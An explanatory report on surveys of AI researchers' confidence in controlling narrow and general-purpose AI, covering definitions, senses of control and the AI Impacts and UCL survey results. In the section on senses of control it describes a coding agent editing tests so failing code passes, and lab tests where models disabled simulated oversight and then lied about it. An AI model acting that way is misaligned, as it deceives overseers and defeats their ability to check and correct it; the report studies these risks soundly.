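# How confident AI researchers are in controlling narrow and general-purpose AI systems

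## What do "narrow", "general-purpose" and "control" mean?

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system performs one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing Go. A general-purpose system performs many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, translating it and writing the program that sends it. People often say that AI researchers trust narrow systems to stay under human control and doubt that general-purpose ones will. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, gives a strong version of the underlying argument: engineers can build powerful AI tools that remain under meaningful human control, but superhuman general-purpose AI would be "inherently uncontrollable". *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) draws a similar contrast between AlphaZero, which plays board games within a fixed scope, and AutoGPT, an open-ended agent that would need continuous monitoring.

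These arguments about machines don't show what researchers believe, which is what the claim is about. No survey found so far compares researchers' confidence in controlling the two kinds of system. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also gives some reason to doubt the second half of the claim. It argues that advanced AI is very probably uncontrollable, but concedes that most researchers who worry about AI safety think the control problem is solvable. Because the evidence is indirect, how to interpret it depends heavily on what respondents understood the terms to mean.

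### Kinds of system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, defines "narrow AI" as systems that do one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results, classifying animal species or playing chess. It defines "general-purpose AI" as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks across different domains. Aguirre adds that developers have to retrain a narrow system before it can take on a new task.

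The European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to the distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of many other products. The Act separately defines a general-purpose AI system as one that uses such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. A hospital might buy software that runs on a general-purpose model but only drafts discharge letters. Because the product is narrow even though its model is general, respondents to a survey question about "AI systems" would have to decide which of the two to consider.

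Developers cannot measure "significant generality", so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation. The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality. In one of its examples, a speech-transcription model trained with ten times that much computation meets both criteria, but is still not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A chess or weather model trained with the same amount does not meet the criteria, because it produces no language.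 A model trained with less computation can qualify if it is broadly competent. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* notes, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Definitions differ on how to classify protein-structure predictors, which work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a well-known classification that lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor, as narrow. Bengio and colleagues count the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, because scientists can adapt such models to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind and design new peptides. The Commission's rule of thumb would presumably exclude it, since it generates neither language nor pictures. For questions of control, "narrow"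 seems the better word, because all of those tasks lie within one area of biology. But respondents to a poll about "general-purpose AI" could include or exclude AlphaFold 3, depending on which definition they had in mind.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to more capable systems than "general-purpose AI" does, and authors define it differently. Bengio and colleagues define it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, used the term for AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, possibly with other advanced capabilities. A system could meet that definition and still perform badly at many other tasks. Aguirre requires AGI to combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence,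 at or above the top human level.

The AI Impacts surveys, a series of polls of published AI researchers, define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from late 2019, used a similar but looser standard, which requires machines to be able to do every or almost every task people can do now, but not to do them better or more cheaply. All of these definitions require much more than the ability to do many tasks. A system that writes mediocre letters in forty languages is general-purpose, but it is not AGI or HLMI under any of them. So a researcher's doubts about controlling HLMI do not automatically apply to the general-purpose systems people already use.

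The word "agent" now commonly means a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, with little human direction of each step. Older usage was much broader. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which arguably includes a thermostat. EU law does not define "AI agent". The European Commission describes the term as colloquial and adds that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model. If most current agents are also general-purpose, doubts about agents and doubts about breadth will tend to appear together in opinion data, and it is hard to tell which explains the answers.

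Tool AI, usually contrasted with agents, is AI that serves human decisions without pursuing goals of its own. It does not have to be narrow. Aguirre's version excludes only systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, so a tool can be very broad or very capable.

### Breadth, capability and autonomy

People often conflate three properties when they call a system "general": how many kinds of task it can do, how well it does them, and how much it acts without direction. Researchers who classify systems usually separate these properties. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework as grading performance from "emerging" to "superhuman", using the same grades for narrow and general systems, and treating autonomy as a separate dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also separate autonomy from generality.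 According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object to treating generality as binary and propose five levels based on the number and diversity of tasks an agent has mastered.

Four familiar kinds of system come out very differently:

| System | Breadth | Capability | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go program, such as AlphaZero | One game or a few board games | Superhuman | Chooses every move alone, but can do nothing except move |
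| Protein-structure predictor, such as AlphaFold | One family of problems in biology | Superhuman | Very low: returns a prediction on request |
| Chatbot | Very many tasks, mostly in language | Uneven | Low: answers, then waits |
| Coding agent, such as Claude Code | Software, plus whatever software can reach | High in programming, uneven elsewhere | High: plans, runs commands and revises its work over many steps |

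The superhuman ratings for AlphaZero and AlphaFold come from the "Levels of AGI" table; the other placements are approximate. Narrow systems can be highly capable, and general-purpose systems can perform poorly. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) notes that five years earlier, the leading general-purpose language models could rarely produce a coherent paragraph. The much stronger models of late 2025 still had what Bengio and colleagues call "jagged" abilities, answering expert-level science questions but struggling to count the objects in a picture. EU law also treats generality and capability separately. The European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models, only once it passes a second, higher threshold of 10^25 operations.

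Autonomy also varies independently of generality. A self-driving car does only one job but needs no driver, while a chatbot that can discuss almost anything responds only when someone sends it a message.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act "without external direction or control", which makes "more autonomous systems are less controlled" true by definition. It is more useful to ask whether a system that needs no step-by-step guidance still does what people wanted and stops when they tell it to. A self-driving car with a working emergency stop is autonomous and, in that respect, under control. People also commonly assume that breadth makes a system harder to control even when capability and autonomy are held fixed, but that is a separate question.

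### Senses of control

"Control" has at least three meanings in this debate, and a person can be confident about one and not the others.

One sense of "control" is intended behaviour, meaning that the system does what its developers or users meant it to do. This can fail in two ways. A system that makes mistakes at the intended task lacks what Bengio and colleagues call "reliability", the consistent performance of its intended function. A system that competently does some other task lacks "alignment", which they define as the propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

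Another meaning is operator control, where the people running a system can correct or stop it when it misbehaves. This is close to the 2026 report's glossary definition of "control", which includes adjusting a system's behaviour and halting it.

In its widest sense, control means that people as a whole keep the power to decide what AI does in their societies. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control scenario" to mean that one or more general-purpose systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They also describe a passive form, in which people gradually lose control because they rely on AI for so many decisions, even though no system resists them.

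A Go program is intended to win, and the rules of the game define winning exactly, so there is little room for a gap between what the designers asked for and what they wanted, though the program may still play a bad move. Operator control is almost trivial because someone can close the program, and no move on the board could prevent that. Collective authority hardly comes up, because nobody's power depends on the outcome of a Go game. Some other narrow systems are less clear. A search-ranking model is narrow by the 2026 report's examples, but if hundreds of millions of people let it determine what they read, the passive form of lost control might apply to it.

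Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a failing set of tests pass. The agent could repair the program, or it could edit the tests so that they no longer detect the fault. Editing the tests would be "reward hacking", where a system finds a shortcut that scores well without achieving the real goal. The programmer's instruction does not rule out this shortcut, whereas the rules of Go define what counts as winning.

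An operator can usually stop an agent by ending its process and withdrawing its passwords, but has to notice a problem in time, and an agent that works quickly with wide permissions leaves less time to notice. Operators also cannot assume that an agent will leave the monitoring alone. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. The settings were contrived, so the tests show that this behaviour is possible but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

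One coding agent on one laptop doesn't threaten collective authority, but far more capable successors might, and so might a world in which agents write most software and few people can check it.

Controlling an AI system in one sense does not guarantee control in the others. An agent might do exactly what its owner intends, and stop whenever told to, while the owner uses it to take power from everyone else. Relatedly, Aguirre argues that many of the dangers of AGI would remain even if engineers solved alignment.

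The definitions can also determine the result of the comparison. Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one involving general-purpose AI, which is reasonable in a review of general-purpose AI. But under that definition, narrow systems cannot cause such a scenario, however badly they fail. If someone cites expert worry about "loss of control" as evidence that researchers trust narrow AI more, their conclusion follows partly from the definition.

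### Measures of confidence

Surveys record confidence in several forms, including probabilities. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress*, researchers in aggregate gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. That figure doesn't measure confidence in control, but an estimate of arrival can be combined with an estimate of control. If someone gives a 50% chance that such machines exist by some date, and a 10% chance of losing control of them if they do, the chance of both is 5%. A report could quote either the 10% or the 5% to describe the same opinion.

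Other surveys measure agreement with a statement. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely could still agree because the harm would be enormous, or because thinking about such risks is part of a researcher's job.

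A third form, used in some AI Impacts survey questions, is a rating of concern on a scale that might run from none to extreme. Concern depends on both how likely something is and how bad it would be. For example, a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that people permanently lose control of AI would look fairly confident in control if asked for a probability. But she could also strongly agree that researchers should be concerned, and rate her own concern as "high".

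The same mixture can mislead in the other direction with narrow systems. A researcher may be unconcerned about a Go program because a lost game hurts nobody, but her lack of concern isn't evidence about whether she could predict its next move or correct a flaw in its play.

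## What do repeated surveys of published AI researchers show about controlling advanced AI?

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has the longest record of what AI researchers expect from advanced AI. Since 2016 it has run four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which asks people who publish at leading AI venues when machines will match human workers and how good or bad the consequences will be. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a forerunner to the series in 2012–13. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists their poll among the field's major surveys.

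One question in the series is about the chance that human inability to control future AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In 2023 the median answer was 10%. Most people who got the question thought this outcome unlikely, but at least half put the chance at 10% or more.

The table shows how the main results have changed. The numbers of respondents come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' notice of the latest round. The dates for HLMI, the surveys' term for machines that outdo human workers at every task, come from Portfolio, a Hungarian news site.

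| Round | Respondents | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% (one question) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% on two questions, 10% on one |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% on three questions, 10% on one |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% on the general question |

### How AI Impacts runs the survey

AI Impacts invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to take part in its 2016 and 2022 surveys. In 2023 it added three more conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team writes individually to every author whose contact details it can find, about 20,000 people in 2023.

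This rule spares AI Impacts from judging who counts as an expert. But it selects people for publishing AI research, whether or not they study control. A researcher who makes image recognition run faster and one who works on overseeing agents both qualify. The results therefore describe opinion in the research field, and most respondents have no special knowledge of the control problem.

AI Impacts keeps its survey invitation deliberately vague. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also paid respondents $50, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders to keep people who already cared about the subject from dominating the sample. It tested the questions on volunteers, who explained aloud what they thought each one meant as they took the survey.

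AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different questions and to different versions of the same question, so no one sees every question and most questions reach between 5% and 50% of respondents. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and even the most-skipped question got answers from 90%. Some readers have wrongly taken the smaller numbers to mean that people skipped the questions on extinction. Because the assignment is random, the groups answering different versions of a question should be similar, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording.

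Comparisons between years are less reliable because the respondents changed when the list of venues grew from two to six in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that round's questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The change in respondents could explain some of the twelve-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, although the arrival of ChatGPT between the two rounds is an obvious alternative explanation. The answers about extinction hardly changed when the pool expanded.

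### The question about losing control

AI Impacts ran the 2023 round in October and got answers from about 15% of the people it contacted. Nearly everyone who completed the survey received one of three versions of a question about catastrophe.

In the general version, respondents estimated the probability that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a comparably lasting state of "severe disempowerment". The control version replaced that cause with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general question.

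About half of the respondents got the general version. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that reused the question, reports 1,321 answers with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very large probabilities. The control and hundred-year versions each went to about a quarter of the respondents, or between 600 and 700 people.

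The control version had the higher median. AI Impacts says that one of its four questions on extremely bad outcomes had a median of 10% and the others 5%. The general question had a median of 5%, as did a separate question that everyone received about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, and AI Impacts assumes 5% when it discusses the hundred-year version, so the 10% must belong to the control version.

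These answers are inconsistent. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so its probability should be equal or lower, yet the median for the control version was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes an outcome easier to picture, and people often judge a specific story more probable than the broader category that contains it. Respondents also favour round answers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, which exaggerates the effect because a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

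AI Impacts cautiously concludes that the typical respondent sees at least a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similar, at any time and by any route, since the median on every version of the question was at least 5%. This seems a fair description of the answers, and it does not depend on which wording is best.

It is harder to turn the 10% into a level of confidence in control, because the question combines at least whether anyone builds advanced AI, whether people fail to control it and whether the failure is catastrophic. Two researchers who are both certain that advanced AI is coming could both answer 10% and still differ in their confidence in control. One might see a 30% chance that people fail to control it and think one failure in three would be catastrophic. The other might see only a 10% chance of failure but think any failure would be catastrophic. The first is 70%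 confident in control and the second 90%. A respondent's answer is therefore a minimum for the chance they give to losing control, and their actual estimate could be much higher.

The question also doesn't specify what kind of system fails. "Future advanced AI systems" presumably made most respondents think of something at or beyond human level, but the phrase doesn't mention HLMI or generality, and AI Impacts asked no matching question about narrow systems. The outcome is also vague because it combines extinction with severe disempowerment. AI Impacts included both because it cares about anything that would effectively end humanity's future, and it acknowledges that this hides how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. It suspects that extinction's share is low, because some respondents described other disasters in their comments. This matters less for the question of control,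 since permanent disempowerment is close to what people mean by permanently losing control.

Doubts about control coexisted with optimism. AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results reports that 68% of participants thought HLMI was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Across the four questions, between a third and a half of all participants put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more. A news report could therefore accurately emphasize either most researchers' hope about superhuman AI or the substantial risk that a large minority see.

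### The 2024 round

AI Impacts collected its most recent answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Its 2023 round had almost 1,200 more respondents, so AI Impacts' notice cannot be right in calling this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

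On the general question, the median rose to 10% from 5% a year earlier, and the mean rose to 18.3% from 16.2%. The doubling of the median makes the change in opinion look larger than it was, and the mean is a better guide to its size. The median jumps to 10% once more than half of respondents answer 10% or higher, even if only a few in a hundred have changed their answer. When AI Impacts pooled the three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 answers were 10% or higher, compared with between a third and a half in 2023, depending on the question. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about two and a half points, so the true share could be on either side of one half.

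Answers varied more than the averages suggest. In the pooled data, 26% of respondents gave a probability of 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania cites a December 2024 survey, apparently this one, in which a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything and that outsiders have no consensus to defer to. The answers do show a lack of consensus on a number. They also rule out broad agreement that control will fail, which a typical reader would infer from the claim that "researchers doubt advanced AI can be controlled", since only a minority of respondents thought catastrophe more likely than not.

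A commenter on Hanania's essay suggests that some respondents who gave low probabilities may have expected governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, their answers reflect confidence that people will stop building a system they can't control, rather than confidence that engineers will manage to control it. The survey question does not distinguish between these two reasons for optimism.

AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In the 2024 round, 46% of respondents thought a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 43% thought the same about AI causing a catastrophe. Both scenarios are close to loss of control. The most worrying scenarios were different ones:

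| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern, 2024 |
|---|---|
| AI makes false information, such as deepfakes, easier to spread | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, authoritarian rulers control populations, or inequality grows | 69–72% each |
| Powerful AI with badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

In most of the higher-ranked scenarios, the operator has no trouble controlling the system. A propagandist making fake videos, for example, gets the output he asked for and needs only a video generator. Researchers appear to worry more about people misusing controllable AI than about AI escaping control. However, ratings of concern mix likelihood with severity, so they do not show that researchers think misuse is harder to prevent. The ratings may also reflect that misinformation is already familiar, whereas a misaligned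 superhuman system is hypothetical.

Respondents also disagreed about what to do about the risks. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace grew from 5% to 9%. They agreed more about research, with 72% wanting more or much more work on AI safety. They might want this because they doubt current methods of control, or because they think the problem is solvable and worth solving.

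### How wording changes the answers

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded or presented. The largest one in the series affects the dates respondents forecast. AI Impacts asks some respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible and others when every occupation will be fully automatable. In the 2024 round, the group gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of full automation by 2098.

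The two answers seem inconsistent. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than HLMI, but the respondents as a group placed it 56 years later. The question is about when machines could do the work, not when firms will use them, so slow adoption does not explain the gap, though some respondents may have missed the difference. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large and think differences in definition and wording contribute. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of particular jobs that seem hard to automate, such as nursing or plumbing, while "every task" stays abstract.

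The gap has persisted across rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, gives 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, a difference of 69 years. AI Impacts warned in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that its headline HLMI forecast was biased because it left out the answers on full automation, which had been strikingly later in the 2016 survey.

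The difference between the two dates matters a great deal for confidence in control. A researcher who expected HLMI in 2042 was allowing the field 18 years from the time of the survey to learn how to control it, while one who expected full automation in 2098 was allowing 74 years. The same researcher might be pessimistic about control on the shorter schedule and relaxed about it on the longer one, and the schedule they have in mind may depend on which question they were asked.

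How a question is asked also affects people's estimates of the probability of extinction, perhaps enormously. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), which AI Impacts discusses, one group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Perhaps AI researchers who write "5%" mean only "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

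AI Impacts replies that a person who believed in a chance of 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. It also argues that many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be odd if all of those were attempts to express tiny risks. Its third argument is that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers than people who had not, whereas confusion about small probabilities should fade with reflection. These are reasonable arguments against the most extreme reading, that the true figure is close to zero, but they don't show that the answers would stay at 5% or 10% if the format changed. AI Impacts could easily test this by giving a random group of its respondents the "1 in X" version.

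Other critics object to asking about extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the 2023 question for promoting the idea it is meant to measure. It also links interest in such scenarios to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Sceptics also point out that publishing a machine-learning paper doesn't give someone special knowledge of the long-run future.

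In response to the objection that the survey prompted researchers' concern about extinction, AI Impacts says that half of the respondents in 2023 were first asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality. It accepts that the forecasts are unreliable and should count only as rough estimates, but argues that the survey disproves the old claim that nobody working in AI was worried. Although the forecasts are poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, they are much better evidence that many researchers don't take control of advanced AI for granted. Prompting is a bigger problem when judging how much researchers prioritise the risk. A person may give extinction a 10% chance when asked but never think of it otherwise, and very few researchers mentioned it in a University College London survey that let them name their own concerns.

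### The researchers who did not answer

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. If those who replied were more worried than the rest, the results overstate concern among published researchers. The largest possible size of this non-response bias is easy to calculate.

Suppose AI Impacts had invited 1,000 eligible researchers. About 100 would have replied, and 51 of those would have given a probability of at least 10%. The share among everyone invited would then be about 5% (51 in 1,000) if none of the other 900 would have given such an answer, and about 95% (951 in 1,000) if all of them would have. Without assumptions about those who didn't reply, the survey shows only that the true share lies between those limits. The higher response rate in 2023 narrows the range only slightly. With 15% replying, and between a third and a half of them giving 10% or more,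 it still runs from about 5% to over 90%.

Nobody should believe either end of that range. For the true share to be 5%, worried researchers would have to be about twenty times as likely to reply as unworried ones. It is more informative to ask how much a moderate bias would matter. If worried researchers are *k* times as likely to reply, then the odds of being worried among all invited researchers are the odds among respondents divided by *k*:

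p / (1 − p) = (0.51 / 0.49) / k

Here *p* is the share of all invited researchers who would give at least 10%. If worried researchers are twice as likely to reply, *p* is about 34%. If they are three times as likely, it is about 26%. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar calculation when discussing the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. He supposed that 40% of respondents gave at least 10% and that worried people were three times as likely to answer, which would put the true share at about 20%. A fairly strong bias would therefore halve the share but not eliminate it. A very slight bias would be enough to bring the 2024 median back below 10%, because 51% is so close to half.

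AI Impacts thinks nonresponse bias is small, and most of its evidence comes from the 2023 survey. Part of its case is what people did after opening the survey. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the final page. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. AI Impacts argues that if the subject of extinction put people off, more of them would have left when they reached it. Even if the 5% who began answering but didn't reach the final page had been the least worried respondents, the median answers on extinction would still have been 5%.

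This is good evidence about people who opened the survey, but weaker evidence about the much larger number who ignored the email, since they never reached a question that could have put them off. For that group, AI Impacts relies on the invitation having been vague. A recipient might still recognise Grace's name or remember an earlier round, so in 2022 the team varied the institutions and logos in its emails and found no consistent effect on replies. AI Impacts acknowledges that this was not a careful experiment, because it was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

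People who work on AI safety probably reply to these surveys more often than other researchers. Some wrote to AI Impacts to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been "a particular interest" of theirs, which is a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on AI safety.

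A few researchers refuse to take part on principle. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't responded. Twelve people used it, and two of them objected to what such research leads to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. A tiny informal poll suggested that reasons like these might account for 10% of non-respondents, which AI Impacts considers too high. Even if that figure were right, and all of those people would have given an answer below 10%, the 51% would fall only to about 46%.

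Differences in response rates between demographic groups don't clearly suggest that the survey exaggerated researchers' concern. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate in 2023 and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often than average, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimates of those risks.

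AI Impacts' best argument that its 2023 result did not depend on activists taking part comes from respondents who had hardly considered the subject. The survey asked everyone how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who answered "very little" or "a little", the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as in the whole sample. These people are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey out of alarm about the subject.

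That result does not rule out every kind of bias. Among researchers who had thought little about AI risk, those who responded might still differ from those who didn't. For example, people who feel vaguely uneasy might be more willing to answer questions about the future than people who find such questions silly. The clustering of answers at exactly 5%, which makes the median jump between rounds, also means that two groups can have the same median but quite different shares of very worried people. And the check supports the 2023 median of 5%, not the 2024 median of 10%. Overall, AI Impacts makes a convincing case that a large minority of published researchers would put the risk at 5% or more, and a weaker case that half would put it at 10% or more.

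*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed a group in which self-selection was strong, the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the organisers asked the audience a version of AI Impacts' general question, and the average answer was 50.5%, about three times the average among researchers in 2023. Self-selection may not explain the whole difference, because the organisers changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a free answer, and the event took place more than two years later. Still, AI Impacts' respondents do not look much like people who came to an event because they were worried.

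To get more people to answer, a critic in the thread with Christiano suggested drawing a random sample of perhaps 4,000 researchers and offering each around $100. AI Impacts agrees that it could pay some respondents much more than $50 and see whether their answers differ. If the answers did not differ, the range of plausible bias would shrink considerably.

Other researchers are missing because AI Impacts never invited them. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts expects people at frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable models, to be under-represented because those firms publish less and less at the six venues. These people train the largest general-purpose systems and know most about how they behave before release. It is unclear which way their absence biases the results. They might be more confident because they work on controls that outsiders have not seen, or less confident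 because they have watched those controls fail. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the related possibility that expert surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make HLMI seem closer than it would in a broader sample. In 2023 AI Impacts found medians of at least 5% among both industry and academic researchers, but "industry" includes many companies that have never built a frontier model.

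## What do surveys with other samples and questions find?

AI Impacts describes a catastrophe to researchers and asks how likely it is. A team at University College London (UCL) instead asked researchers to name their main worry in their own words. Only about 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or does it irreversible harm, and 4% mentioned alignment or control. The team's paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), calls this a "corrective" to the AI safety field's attention to long-term, speculative risks.

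### The University College London survey

The UCL team surveyed recent authors on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language. These had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed a random 99,516 of them. The survey ran for a month from 20 June 2024. The team analysed 4,260 responses, more than AI Impacts has had in any round.

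This is a broader group than AI Impacts' respondents, who had all published at one of a few leading venues. It includes scientists and engineers from other fields who apply AI tools, and social scientists who study AI. A quarter of the respondents said their job involved AI only "somewhat" or less. The sample adds little evidence about people at frontier companies, since 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The answers are also more than two years old.

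In the final sample, 3,718 people wrote a response to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team first tried to sort the responses with software, which did not work well, and then sorted them by hand. One researcher read a tenth of the responses and came up with 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and assigned up to three to each response. The main coder describes this process in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

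The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Several less common categories concern control in one sense or another:

| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 4.0% | Made-up answers and other limits in accuracy and robustness |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control |
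| Black box | 3.8% | Reasoning that people cannot see into or explain |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | The development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Human in the loop | 1.9% | Too little human oversight of AI decisions |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing agency or meaning through automation |

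These categories overlap. One respondent wrote that AGI was approaching and that "we are not ready in terms of safety". The team filed this answer under safety, not alignment or existential risk. Another respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems gain agency, capability and generality. The team filed that answer under disempowerment, although it is close to the outcome that AI Impacts asks about. It is also a rare case of a respondent naming generality as part of the problem.

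The 3% is therefore too narrow a measure of worry about control. The related categories are alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, human in the loop, safety and disempowerment. Their percentages can't simply be added, because the published percentages for all categories total about 137%, which means the average answer was placed in roughly 1.4 categories. Together, these six categories would cover 4% of answers if they overlapped completely and about 14%, still a small minority, if they didn't overlap at all. Karanam similarly writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI.

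Worries about performance and opacity were about as common as worries about alignment. Performance and opacity bear on whether a system behaves as intended, in narrow systems as well as general-purpose ones. A respondent who complained that AI systems are "almost always blackboxes" could have been thinking of a chatbot or a program that reads X-rays, since both are usually large neural networks. None of the 51 categories separates narrow AI from general-purpose AI.

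The team asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining it, and 51% agreed. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not, who were more likely to name hype (10% against 2%). Fear of losing control therefore tends to go with expecting very general systems, which is indirect evidence for the common claim about researchers. But the difference doesn't show that one belief causes the other, and about 95% of the people who thought AGI inevitable named something else.

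### The argument over who answered and what they were asked

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts quotes a different rate for the same survey. The reason is that the rate depends on which responses one counts:

| Stage | People | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Entered the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

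The UCL team's response rate follows a standard definition that counts partly finished questionnaires. A reader could easily mistake it for the share of people whose answers the team used, which is little more than half as large. AI Impacts' response rate is ambiguous in the same way. According to the numbers in Portfolio, AI Impacts' 2024 round had a response rate of 10% counting every response and 8% counting only those it analysed. The first is modestly higher than the UCL team's equivalent rate, and the second is nearly twice as high. The second comparison is a little unfair to the UCL team, which discarded every unfinished questionnaire.

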